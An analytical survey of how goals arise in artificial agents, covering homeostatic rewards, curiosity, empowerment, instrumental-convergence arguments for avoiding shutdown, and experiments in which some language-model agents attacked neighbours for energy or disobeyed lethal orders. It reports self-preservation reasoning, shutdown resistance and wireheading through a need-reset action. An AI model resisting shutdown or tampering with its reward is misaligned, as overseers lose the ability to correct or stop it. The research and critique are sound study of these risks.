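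At each step of learning, the agent reads its internal state and its surroundings and chooses an action. The program then computes the reward and moves its estimate of the action's value towards the sum of that reward and the expected value of later rewards. If we ignore later rewards, and the estimate for eating was 10, the reward is 20 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 11.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points, as long as it gives less weight to later rewards and deviations than to earlier ones. Without that discounting, an agent that lets its energy fall from 40 to 10 and then restores it gets rewards of −30 and +30, which add up to zero, the same total as if it had stayed at 40. If each step of delay reduces a reward to 0.9 of its value, the total is −30 + 27, or −3, so the agent does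 better by staying at 40.

Because the agent learns what tends to come next, it can act before anything goes wrong, which a thermostat cannot do. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. When experimenters gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, the drop shrank and was gone after eight days. When they then gave the signal without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to correct its temperature in advance.

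Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review later work in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. They describe simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of needing food, and report that the method also works on physical robots. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* applies the method to Crafter, a survival game. The agent's reward came only from the state of its simulated body, but it learned to attack enemies and build shelters as well as to forage and collect water.

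### What a homeostatic reward leaves out

An agent of this kind looks after only the variables in its drive. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. At each step, that agent either ate the food or passed it to its partner. Each agent's energy was high or low, and the run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row. When the first agent's drive covered only its own energy, it hardly ever shared, even if it could observe that its partner was hungry. When Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the first agent's own, it fed its partner and both stayed alive far longer.

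The selfish agent failed to share even though its partner's starvation also ended its own run. Yoshida and Man point out that eating was always the better choice for its own energy level. There is also a more general reason. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proves that the homeostatic rewards in one run cannot add up to more than the drive at the start, because the drive cannot fall below zero and a need that builds up again brings a penalty before its relief brings a reward. The same limit applies from any later moment, so an agent at its set point, where the drive is zero, can expect at most zero from the rest of its run. A run that stops also earns zero from then on. The reward therefore encourages the agent to stay fed while it is running, but gives it no reason to keep running unless the designer adds a penalty for dying.

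Metoyer tested whether a limit on the total reward makes cheating pointless, using a grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned a reward for finishing and a homeostatic reward for meeting three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. In some runs, it could also reset all three needs to zero with a single free action. Using this action is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage.

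Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action available and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it. The agents that failed earned a reward of about 0.7, but they could have earned more by doing the task. The best solutions, which included one or two resets, earned at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked, while an agent that ignored the task could earn at most 0.75.

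The agents had not come to rely on the reset action either. Their choices were close to random, and when needs grew slowly, they used it less often than chance. Even occasional resets may have been enough to stop them learning to pick up the key. In one set of runs, each need grew by 1/160 per step and the agents reset about once every 16 steps, so a need typically reached only about 0.1 between resets. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so picking up the key would have earned a reward of around 0.01, compared with 0.25 at the starting level of 0.5.

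Penalizing the agents 0.1 per press got them doing the task again in all 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. The needs helped when the agent could not reset them. All 20 runs then succeeded, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone. But when needs grew quickly, some agents picked up the key repeatedly. This happened in 18 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate in one round of tests and in none at the slowest rates. The behavior did not persist in the second task.

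### Curiosity and the noisy television

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own mistakes in predicting the world. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts what it will observe after each action, and the reward is the distance between the prediction and what happens:

*r* = |prediction − observation|

After each step, the program also trains the world model on the new observation, so familiar places stop yielding reward and the agent moves on. The agent therefore explores without a map or a list of places to visit. The same reward can also lead to self-preservation. In a game that sends dead players back to the start, dying returns the agent to the part of the world it already predicts best, where it gets little reward.

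The method fails when part of the world is random. A television showing static produces errors that never shrink, so the agent can stay in front of it indefinitely. Schmidhuber's second proposal that year was to reward learning progress, the fall in error after the world model has trained on the observation. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, go a step further and subtract the lowest error that the model could ever reach. The rewards might look like this:

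| What the agent observes | Error before training | Error after training | Reward for error | Reward for progress | Reward for error above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A door it is learning to open | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Television static | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A familiar wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent doesn't know the lowest possible error, so Bhaskara and Wang train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. One step of their method goes as follows:

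1. The world model makes its prediction, and the program measures the error.
2. The program trains the world model on the observation and measures the error again.
3. It trains the critic to predict this second error from the situation and the action.
4. The reward is the first error minus the critic's estimate.

The critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is easier than predicting it, so it becomes useful before the world model does. In a grid world that mixed predictable and random events, the agent learned its world model faster and ended with a more accurate one than agents rewarded for prediction error or for visiting rare places. Bhaskara and Wang kept this world very simple so that any difference would come from the reward, but their experiment doesn't show how large the advantage would be in richer worlds.

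*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested a similar idea in harder settings. A second network estimates how large the previous world model's error would have been, and the agent is rewarded by how far the current model's error falls below that estimate. They use an estimate because the difference between two single errors can be negative by chance, even when the model has learned something. Their agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze than competing agents and scored higher in Atari games with distracting noise.

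These rewards deal with noise, but they do not distinguish useful knowledge from trivia. A curious agent could spend its time learning the pattern of tiles on a floor if the pattern were long enough.

### Agents that choose their own tasks

This form of curiosity rewards an agent for individual observations. An agent can also set itself a target, practise until it improves and then pick another. The search program for Lenia patterns did this, choosing target positions a little beyond those it had already reached.

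A common way to choose is to keep a record of success at each task and to prefer tasks where the record is changing:

progress = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|

Suppose a robot's success at stacking blocks has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, while its success at opening a drawer has stayed at 95 per cent and its success at juggling has stayed at zero. It will practise stacking, because it has little left to learn about opening the drawer and juggling is still too hard. When its success at stacking levels off, it will switch to another skill. Because the formula treats a fall in success the same as a rise, the robot also goes back to a skill that it is losing.

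Language models can write new tasks in plain words, so the designer no longer has to supply a list. Haidemariam, in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, cites Voyager, a language-model agent from 2023 that builds a library of skills through experiments it chooses itself. Voyager plays Minecraft, and its language model suggests each new task based on what the agent has and where it is.

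An agent that chooses its own tasks also needs a way to decide whether it has completed them, and this is the weak point. If a language model wrongly judges a task complete, the agent records a skill it does not have and may build others on it.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. For an agent in state *s*, it is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*)

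Here *A* is the action, *S*′ is the next state and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. The first term is large when many things could happen next. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action, so it penalises outcomes the agent does not control. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions.

In a deterministic world, the second term is zero and empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a grid cell with four neighbours, which has an empowerment of 2 bits. A permanently dead agent has only one possible next state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that seeks high empowerment therefore avoids dying, although the formula has no term for survival.

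Real environments have too many states to count, so Belikov describes a way to estimate the quantity. After each move, a second network sees where the agent was and where it ended up, and guesses which action it took. The reward is

*r* = log₂ *q* − log₂ *π*

where *q* is the probability that the network gave to the correct action and *π* is the probability with which the agent chose it. If the agent picks each of four moves a quarter of the time and the network always guesses right, the reward is 0 − (−2) = 2 bits. If the agent is dead, every action has the same result, the network can do no better than a quarter, and the reward is 0. The program then trains the network to guess better and the agent to earn more.

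Empowerment barely drops near danger. A cell beside a deadly pit still scores 2 bits for a single move, because falling in counts as one of the four outcomes. Looking further ahead changes the score only slightly. After exactly three moves, an agent on an open grid can be in any of 16 cells, which is 4 bits. With a pit next to its starting point, it has 15 possible outcomes, or 3.9 bits. The agent avoids the pit because its empowerment would be zero at every step after a fall. If the simulation restarts dead agents instead, dying barely reduces empowerment, and the agent no longer has a reason to avoid it.

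*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle from the control it believes it has. An agent that calculates empowerment from a mistaken model may walk into a trap because it expects to have many options there.

Belikov also describes how an agent can get stuck on something that is easy to control. A dial with 16 settings offers 4 bits, twice as much as walking around the grid, so the agent may turn the dial forever. Two agents can keep each other rewarded by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as the replies are predictable. A reward calculated one action at a time can miss what actions achieve together. If a light comes on only when two successive button presses differ, the pair of presses carries 1 bit of information about the light, although each press alone carries none.

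To draw agents away from the dial, Belikov suggests giving them a limited supply of energy and making their movements unreliable when it runs low. Low energy would then reduce empowerment, so the agent would have to leave the dial and recharge, again without any reward for recharging. This is still only a proposed experiment, and the change might just shorten the visits, since an agent that has recharged can go straight back to the dial.

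### Using options instead of keeping them

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, so an agent can score well by sitting in a place with many exits. The neuroscientist Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues developed the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for varying what it actually does. In the simplest version, an agent that takes an action it had probability *π* of choosing receives a reward of −log₂ *π*, and it maximises the discounted total of these rewards. A further term can reward variety in the states it visits.

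An agent that chooses among four actions with equal probability receives a reward of 2 bits per step. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, an agent that continues indefinitely receives a total of 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 bits. A dead agent has only one available action, so it receives no further reward.

Under this principle, the agent behaves less randomly where some moves are fatal. Suppose it stands on a ledge where two of the four moves lead back to open ground and the other two kill it. Choosing evenly among all four gives 2 bits now but only a half chance of surviving, for a total of 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 11. Choosing evenly between the two safe moves gives 1 bit now and certain survival, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The agent therefore avoids the fatal moves, and an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is afraid of heights.

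Like empowerment, this principle works only if the designer models death as a state without options. It also doesn't reward useful behavior. A well-fed agent will keep varying its movements, and if a dial gives it more ways to do so than the rest of its world, it has reason to stay at the dial.

### Active inference and the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle, according to which systems that persist behave as if they were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Active inference is a method of building agents that minimise it by design. If *o* is what the agent observes, *s* is the hidden state of the world and *q*(*s*) is the agent's belief about that state, the free energy is

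*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + KL[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)]

The first term is surprise, which is large when the agent's model gives the observation a low probability. The second measures how far the agent's belief is from the best belief it could hold given the observation. If the evidence makes one of two possibilities 90 per cent likely and the agent still thinks both are equally likely, this term is about 0.51, and it falls to zero when the agent corrects its belief. Perception therefore reduces the second term, while action can reduce surprise by changing what the agent observes.

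A designer gives the agent preferences by building them in as expectations. In the food-sharing simulation, Yoshida and Man gave the agent a model that assigned high energy a probability of 0.95 and low energy a probability of 0.05. Surprise is the negative natural log of the probability, so it is about 0.05 when the agent is well fed and about 3.00 when it is hungry. A meal therefore lowers surprise by about 2.94. They used surprise as the drive, so in their simulation reducing it is the same as earning a homeostatic reward.

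An agent chooses what to do by predicting the results of each plan and picking the one with the lowest expected free energy. In a common form, this is the expected surprise minus the information the plan will provide. Suppose two routes each have a 90 per cent chance of leading to food and an expected surprise of about 0.35. If one also passes a sign that shows which of two equally likely possibilities is true, its score is lower by ln 2, or 0.69, and the agent takes that route. Homeostatic agents usually need a separate bonus to make them explore, but here the formula that leads the agent to food also makes it explore.

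This kind of exploration can also increase an agent's sense of control, or the empowerment it believes it has. *Active Inference* found this in simulations of agents that explore to minimise free energy. The designer therefore doesn't need to add empowerment as an extra goal. But the paper points out that pursuing any objective narrows the actions an agent will consider, which lowers its empowerment.

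The method depends heavily on the expectations built into the agent. An agent that expects nothing in particular about its body could avoid surprise by staying in a dark, silent room. The usual answer, which is correct, is that an animal expects to be fed, so the room becomes more surprising as the animal grows hungry. But this means that self-preservation comes from the built-in expectation, and an agent built to expect an empty battery would drain its battery.

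Another objection to the principle is that it fits nearly anything that lasts. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, note that even simple feedback systems can be described as drawing inferences from a model of the world, when the model exists only in the observer's description. We could say that Ashby's thermostat expects the bath to be at 37°C and acts to confirm its expectation, but this wouldn't help us predict anything that we couldn't already predict from how the lever and the gas tap work.

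Friston replies that the principle is a mathematical starting point, like the principle of least action in physics, and that only the models built on it can be tested. Other researchers have worked out exact rules for matching a mechanism's states to beliefs, which makes the description less arbitrary. Horibe and Suzuki accept that these rules help, but point out that the approach starts with a system that already regulates itself and does not explain how such a system arises.

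The objection holds against using the principle as evidence of agency, because a description that also fits a thermostat cannot show that something has goals of its own. It is weaker against using active inference to build agents, because the model and expectations are parts of such an agent's program, and changing them changes what the agent does.

### Whose goal is it?

In each of these methods, a person wrote the rule that generates the goals. Haidemariam argues that an artificial system can nevertheless have an objective of its own, and calls the engineered ability to form and revise goals "synthetic teleology", teleology being explanation in terms of purposes. The proposal, which appeared in January 2026, is theoretical. Its central equation is

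*G*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*G*ₜ, *S*ₜ, Δₜ, *E*ₜ)

where *G* is the current goal, *S* is what the system knows about its situation, Δ is the gap between the two, and *E* is a set of constraints such as safety rules and time limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the agent's actions to serve a fixed objective. This rule changes the objective.

Haidemariam counts an objective as the system's own if it works as an internal control variable that the system keeps, revises or drops in response to its own feedback rather than to a direct command. In Haidemariam's example, an agent has the goal of writing a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches the literature, finds very little and registers a large gap between the goal and the evidence. It then changes the goal to a survey of agentic AI in general, with a subsection on finance.

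The definition captures a real difference in behavior between agents that can revise a task and those that only carry it out. But its requirement for ownership of a goal is weak. A heating system that lowers its own set point when it detects an open window would meet it. In the example, the agent reduces a gap between what someone asked for and what it could find, so the revised goal still serves the original request.

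Horibe and Suzuki apply a stricter standard, distinguishing objectives that someone assigns to a system from those that the system generates by regulating itself. In their view, today's artificial systems have only the first kind. A network may find its own way of compressing images, for example, but it does so to meet a target its designers chose.

An outside origin cannot be enough to disqualify a goal, however, since bacteria did not choose their receptors and people do not choose to feel hunger. A more useful difference is what happens when the system fails to meet the goal. Metoyer's agents could set their needs to zero without harm, because the needs were only numbers in a program. A bacterium is precarious, so changing what its receptors signal would not protect it. A robot that regulates its real battery charge is somewhere between the two, because if it falsifies the reading, it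 will stop moving but remain intact.

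## Why almost any goal can make staying in operation useful

A robot that regulates its own battery charge keeps itself running because an engineer gave it that goal. An agent with a different goal may also have a reason to keep running, since it can do little to achieve any goal once someone switches it off. Staying in operation is then an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

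The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument at a conference in 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it can't play chess, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own standard. Omohundro concludes that the robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody had told it to protect itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

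The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence. Agents that pursue very different final goals may still share many instrumental goals, which are useful as means to those ends. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

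### The argument step by step

Applied to survival, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal that extends some way into the future.
2. It is more likely to reach that goal if it keeps running.
3. It can recognise this and act on it.
4. Nothing else it cares about outweighs the benefit.

If all four are true, the agent will act to keep itself running, even if it places no value on its own survival.

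The second and fourth premises can be combined in a formula. Let *V* be the value of the goal to the agent, *p*(on) and *p*(off) its chances of success if it keeps running or stops, and *c* the cost of preventing a shutdown. The agent should prevent it if

*V* × (*p*(on) − *p*(off)) > *c*

Suppose achieving the goal is worth 10, and the chance of success is 90 per cent if the agent keeps running and 40 per cent if a weaker program takes over. Staying in operation then adds 5 to the expected value. If the replacement is equally likely to succeed, staying in operation adds nothing. Bostrom makes a similar point about software that can copy itself, which may have little reason to protect any particular copy as long as something with the same goal keeps running.

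For such software, Bostrom regards preserving the goal as more fundamental than survival. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the part of the theory about preserving goals, not the part about survival, arguing that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational.

Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind depend on what it means to "promote" a goal. In the formula, it means raising the probability of success. By that definition, some goals give an agent no reason to survive. For example, an agent whose only goal is never to give a wrong answer is certain to succeed when it is off.

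### Counting outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a formal version of part of the argument. It considers a world with a finite number of states and a reward function that gives each state a number. An optimal agent chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18, so continuing is best in three quarters of the assignments.

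The answer is the same if the four values are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one follows "continue" with probability 3/4. If *n* outcomes can follow "continue" and only one can follow the alternative, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99 per cent when *n* is 99.

The theorem covers more complicated worlds, for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. It applies when the long-run outcomes of one choice include a copy of those of another, meaning a subset that matches them after some relabelling of states. If a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours the larger set. So, of all the ways to arrange the same rewards across the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the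 smaller one. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

The video game Pac-Man illustrates the result when its score is replaced with arbitrary rewards for different states of the game. In the example, one move leads straight to a ghost and a single "game over" state, while the others keep thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

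The agent keeps its options open because the outcome it is aiming for is probably one of them. It gets no reward for the options themselves, unlike an agent told to maximise empowerment.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The figure of three quarters applies when we know nothing about the agent's values. If the agent values shutdown most, the chance that it continues is zero. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of an agent that shuts itself down because it values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less.

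A designer could also give shutdown a smaller advantage. Suppose that the agent's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the designer adds a bonus *c* for shutting down. The chance that the agent still prefers to continue is

*n*/(*n* + 1) − *c* + *c*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1)

The formula is the same if there is no bonus but avoiding shutdown costs the agent *c* in effort or risk.

| Bonus for shutdown, or cost of avoiding it | Chance of continuing, 3 outcomes | Chance of continuing, 99 outcomes |
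|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Extra outcomes raise the chance that an agent continues operating, but never above 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for avoiding shutdown. If *c* were 0.5, even an agent with unlimited options would accept shutdown at least half the time.

A short time horizon makes the number of outcomes irrelevant. Suppose that "continue" leads to a waiting state and then to the three outcomes. An agent that considers only the next step compares the value of waiting with the value of being off. If both values come from the same distribution, it continues with probability 1/2. Turner and colleagues use the same reasoning for an agent that cares only about its next reward when choosing between two rooms.

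A goal confined to the present task gives the agent a reason to survive only until the task is done. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and adds that survival is useful in this case only until the agent has fetched the coffee. After that, all the outcomes are equally good by the agent's goal, so it has no reason to resist shutdown.

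Bostrom points out that even an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had really made 32, because each check makes success slightly more certain. If checking has no downside, the agent has a reason to continue indefinitely. So the designer also has to make the agent stop when it is confident enough, or penalize further checks.

An agent that does not optimise may ignore the values. If it tosses a coin between stopping and continuing, it continues half the time, and if it always obeys the off switch, it never continues. If it picks one of the four outcomes at random, it continues three quarters of the time, just as often as optimal agents with random values. This last agent is a useful null model because it shows that a high rate of continuing does not establish that an agent is protecting its goal.

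### Options and survival

The results also depend on how we divide the world into outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains ten outcomes and "continue" still leads to three, the chance of continuing falls from 75 to 23 per cent.

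Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who relies on the theorem. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to their choices. The same problem affects the outcomes behind "continue", because if an agent values all three almost equally, they work like a single outcome and the probability is close to 1/2.

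Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of the argument that does not rely on counting. By doing nothing, a surviving agent can bring about roughly what would have happened if it had been destroyed. Survival therefore offers everything that destruction offers, and usually more. The agent does better by surviving under some goals and worse under none. If it chooses at random when two options are equally good, it is more likely than not to survive. Dreamland poses little problem for this version, since an agent outside it could presumably count sheep too.

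The argument is sound in this form, but it assumes that the agent gives up nothing by surviving and does not care whether it is on or off. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs, where each option rules out something the other allows. In those cases, we often cannot predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow allows agents to care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. If such an agent's desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two. Agents with different goals can also need quite different means. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources.

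Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open when an agent makes a series of choices. Suppose a different prize is available each day and the game ends when the agent takes one. The agent will probably wait on the first day because, by the same *n*/(*n* + 1) calculation, the best prize is probably a later one.

But a preference for options can lead an agent to risk its life. In another of Gallow's games, the agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. The game is contrived, since staying alive normally gives an agent more choices, but it shows that the case for survival depends on the agent's situation.

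### How strong the reason is

Gallow and Thorstad both distinguish what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Gallow could use a billion dollars but does not think getting them is worth the time. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that an AI system might seek power only to a limited extent, just as a state can seek power without destroying every competitor.

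*If Anyone Builds It's Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, compares instrumental goals to refuelling. Drivers have many different destinations, but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point. The comparison also illustrates an objection, because a driver with a full tank and a short journey has no reason to stop.

The objection is correct. Survival is useful for most goals, so most agents have some reason to survive, but the strength of that reason depends on what else they value and what they would have to give up to survive. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise what would help them, but he does not say how capable an agent must be before it acts on its reason to survive.

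### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues proved their results only for optimal agents in finite worlds. They noted that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the warning about trained systems and extends the conclusions beyond optimal agents.

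*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two such extensions. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that similar tendencies appear in a broad class of decision-makers whose choices can be redirected by changing their objective. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered agents that learn a goal in training, where many goals may fit the training equally well. They argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

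These extensions answer the objection that no real system is optimal, but they do not show that training gives a system a goal that would make staying in operation useful. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not generally optimise their reward. For example, a robot rewarded for fetching coffee might have learned only a routine for walking to the kitchen and back, in which case it would have no reason to avoid being switched off.

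Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them, so we can infer little about any particular agent from the proportion of rearrangements that favour survival. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, which makes some reward functions more likely than others. The theorem is therefore most useful for making a starting estimate when we know very little about an agent's goals, and we should revise that estimate when we have evidence about its training.

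Training can also strengthen or weaken the tendency. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one language model at successive stages of post-training. The share of answers containing this kind of reasoning rose from 25 to 46 per cent, then fell to 12 per cent.

### What would count as evidence

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes self-preservation in AI agents to their goals, their environment and the actions available to them in combination. If that is right, changing how much survival helps an agent with its task should change its self-preserving behaviour. An agent that had learned to imitate human writing about death, or one that had inherited a general tendency to survive because of selection, should respond differently to the same change.

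| Situation | Survival is useful for the task | Imitation of human writing | Selection for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would leave the task unfinished | Resists | Resists if the situation resembles such writing | Resists |
| The task is already complete | Does not resist | As above | Resists |
| An equally good replacement will finish the task | Does not resist | As above | Resists |
| Shutdown itself completes the task | Seeks shutdown | As above | Resists |

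These predictions each assume a single mechanism, but a real agent could combine several. Imitation is also hard to rule out, because people in stories often try to stay alive to finish something. Researchers could reduce this problem by using unfamiliar tasks, neutral wording and arbitrary numbers.

Researchers could also measure how much an agent will give up to stay on. In the earlier example, staying on was worth 5 when the replacement had a 40 per cent chance of success. If that chance rises to 80 per cent, staying on is worth only 1. An agent that protects itself for the sake of the task should give up 3 to stay on in the first case but not in the second, even if the shutdown is described identically in both.

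An experimenter could run a similar test on the treasure-hunting agents that turned back from lethal poison, since turning back may have helped them collect more treasure. The experimenter could put the last treasure on the poisoned square and let the agent collect it before the poison takes effect. If the agent still refused to step there, the need to stay alive to collect treasure could not explain its refusal.

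## What language-model agents do in simulated worlds without a set goal

In the treasure hunt, agents had a task that survival could help or hinder. Masumori and Ikegami set no task in most of their other experiments, to see whether language-model agents would look after themselves without one.

They adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for food on a grid. Their grid has 30 by 30 cells, and an agent gains 50 units of energy by moving onto food. Each agent sees only its immediate surroundings and keeps notes on its last three steps. It can move, stay put, send messages, give energy to a neighbour, spend 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt gives the agent these rules but no goal, not even survival.

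### Foraging and reproduction

Agents foraged without being told to. They collected two to three times as much energy when the program listed nearby objects by coordinates as when it drew a map in text characters, and GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. The agents also made more long journeys than a random walk would.

Masumori and Ikegami studied unlimited reproduction only in GPT-4o-mini, because growing populations were expensive to run. With plenty of food, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps and few agents died. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, while some saved up much more first. Unlike the foragers that evolved on the simulated beach, every child ran on the same unaltered model as its parent, so selection cannot explain this behaviour.

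Chance might explain much of the agents' reproduction. At each step, the prompt asked the agent to choose from six actions: four moves, staying put and reproducing. An agent that chose at random would reproduce one time in six when it was able to, and with enough food its descendants would also multiply exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movement with a random process, but not their reproduction.

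A similar doubt applies to signs of herding. In a larger experiment, GPT-4.1-mini agents in one part of the grid sometimes scored above 0.8 on the measure of shared direction that Scandola and colleagues used for droplets. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that separate social groups had formed. But agents that run on the same model may prefer the same moves, and would then often move in the same direction without responding to one another. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) found that identical Llama 2 agents chose "x+1" and "y+1" far more often than the opposite moves.

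### Two agents and no food

In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and the two Gemini models each attacked in 50 per cent. One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials.

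When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. They think this may mean that the original attacks reflected genuine survival instincts rather than game-playing. But since a single sentence sharply reduced the attacks, the result fits at least as well with the explanation that they may depend mostly on the kind of scene the prompt leads the model to continue.

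All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. The paper's appendix does not give the number, but the other figures support it. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, shared energy an average of 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches five trials without sharing and one in which it shared twice. The table shows all results, including those from the treasure hunt, as counts out of six.

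| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared | Shared, "game" prompt | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, lethal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
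| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Chance can strongly affect results from samples this small. Five attacks in six trials are compatible with a true rate from about 36 to over 99 per cent. If the game sentence had no effect and GPT-4o's six attacks fell at random among its twelve trials, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 8 per cent of the time.

There is stronger evidence that the poison made agents less likely to obey. Across all eight models, agents obeyed in 45 of 48 trials on the safe route and 31 of 48 on the lethal one, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. GPT-4o-mini contributes little to this difference, since it failed half the time even when the route was safe.

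Only GPT-4o had an attack rate of over 80 per cent, although the paper attributes such rates to "the strongest models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

The prompt also supplied much of the story. It included a warning that agents would die without energy and an option to "attack and kill". Each agent's status report listed its descendants and any agents that had attacked it. A model that has learned to continue human writing can draw on many similar scenes. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wording, such as "attack" alone, and got similar results, so the word "kill" was not responsible. They did not try neutral labels, such as "action A", with a description of how each action changes the energy totals. That would better test whether the agents were following a familiar script.

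Some models from 2024 and 2025 killed a neighbour when they had a way to attack, or disobeyed an order that could kill them, while others in the same position did not. The experiments therefore do not show a universal survival instinct. They also do not show why the models differed, and the results may not hold for newer models.

### Agents with nothing to do

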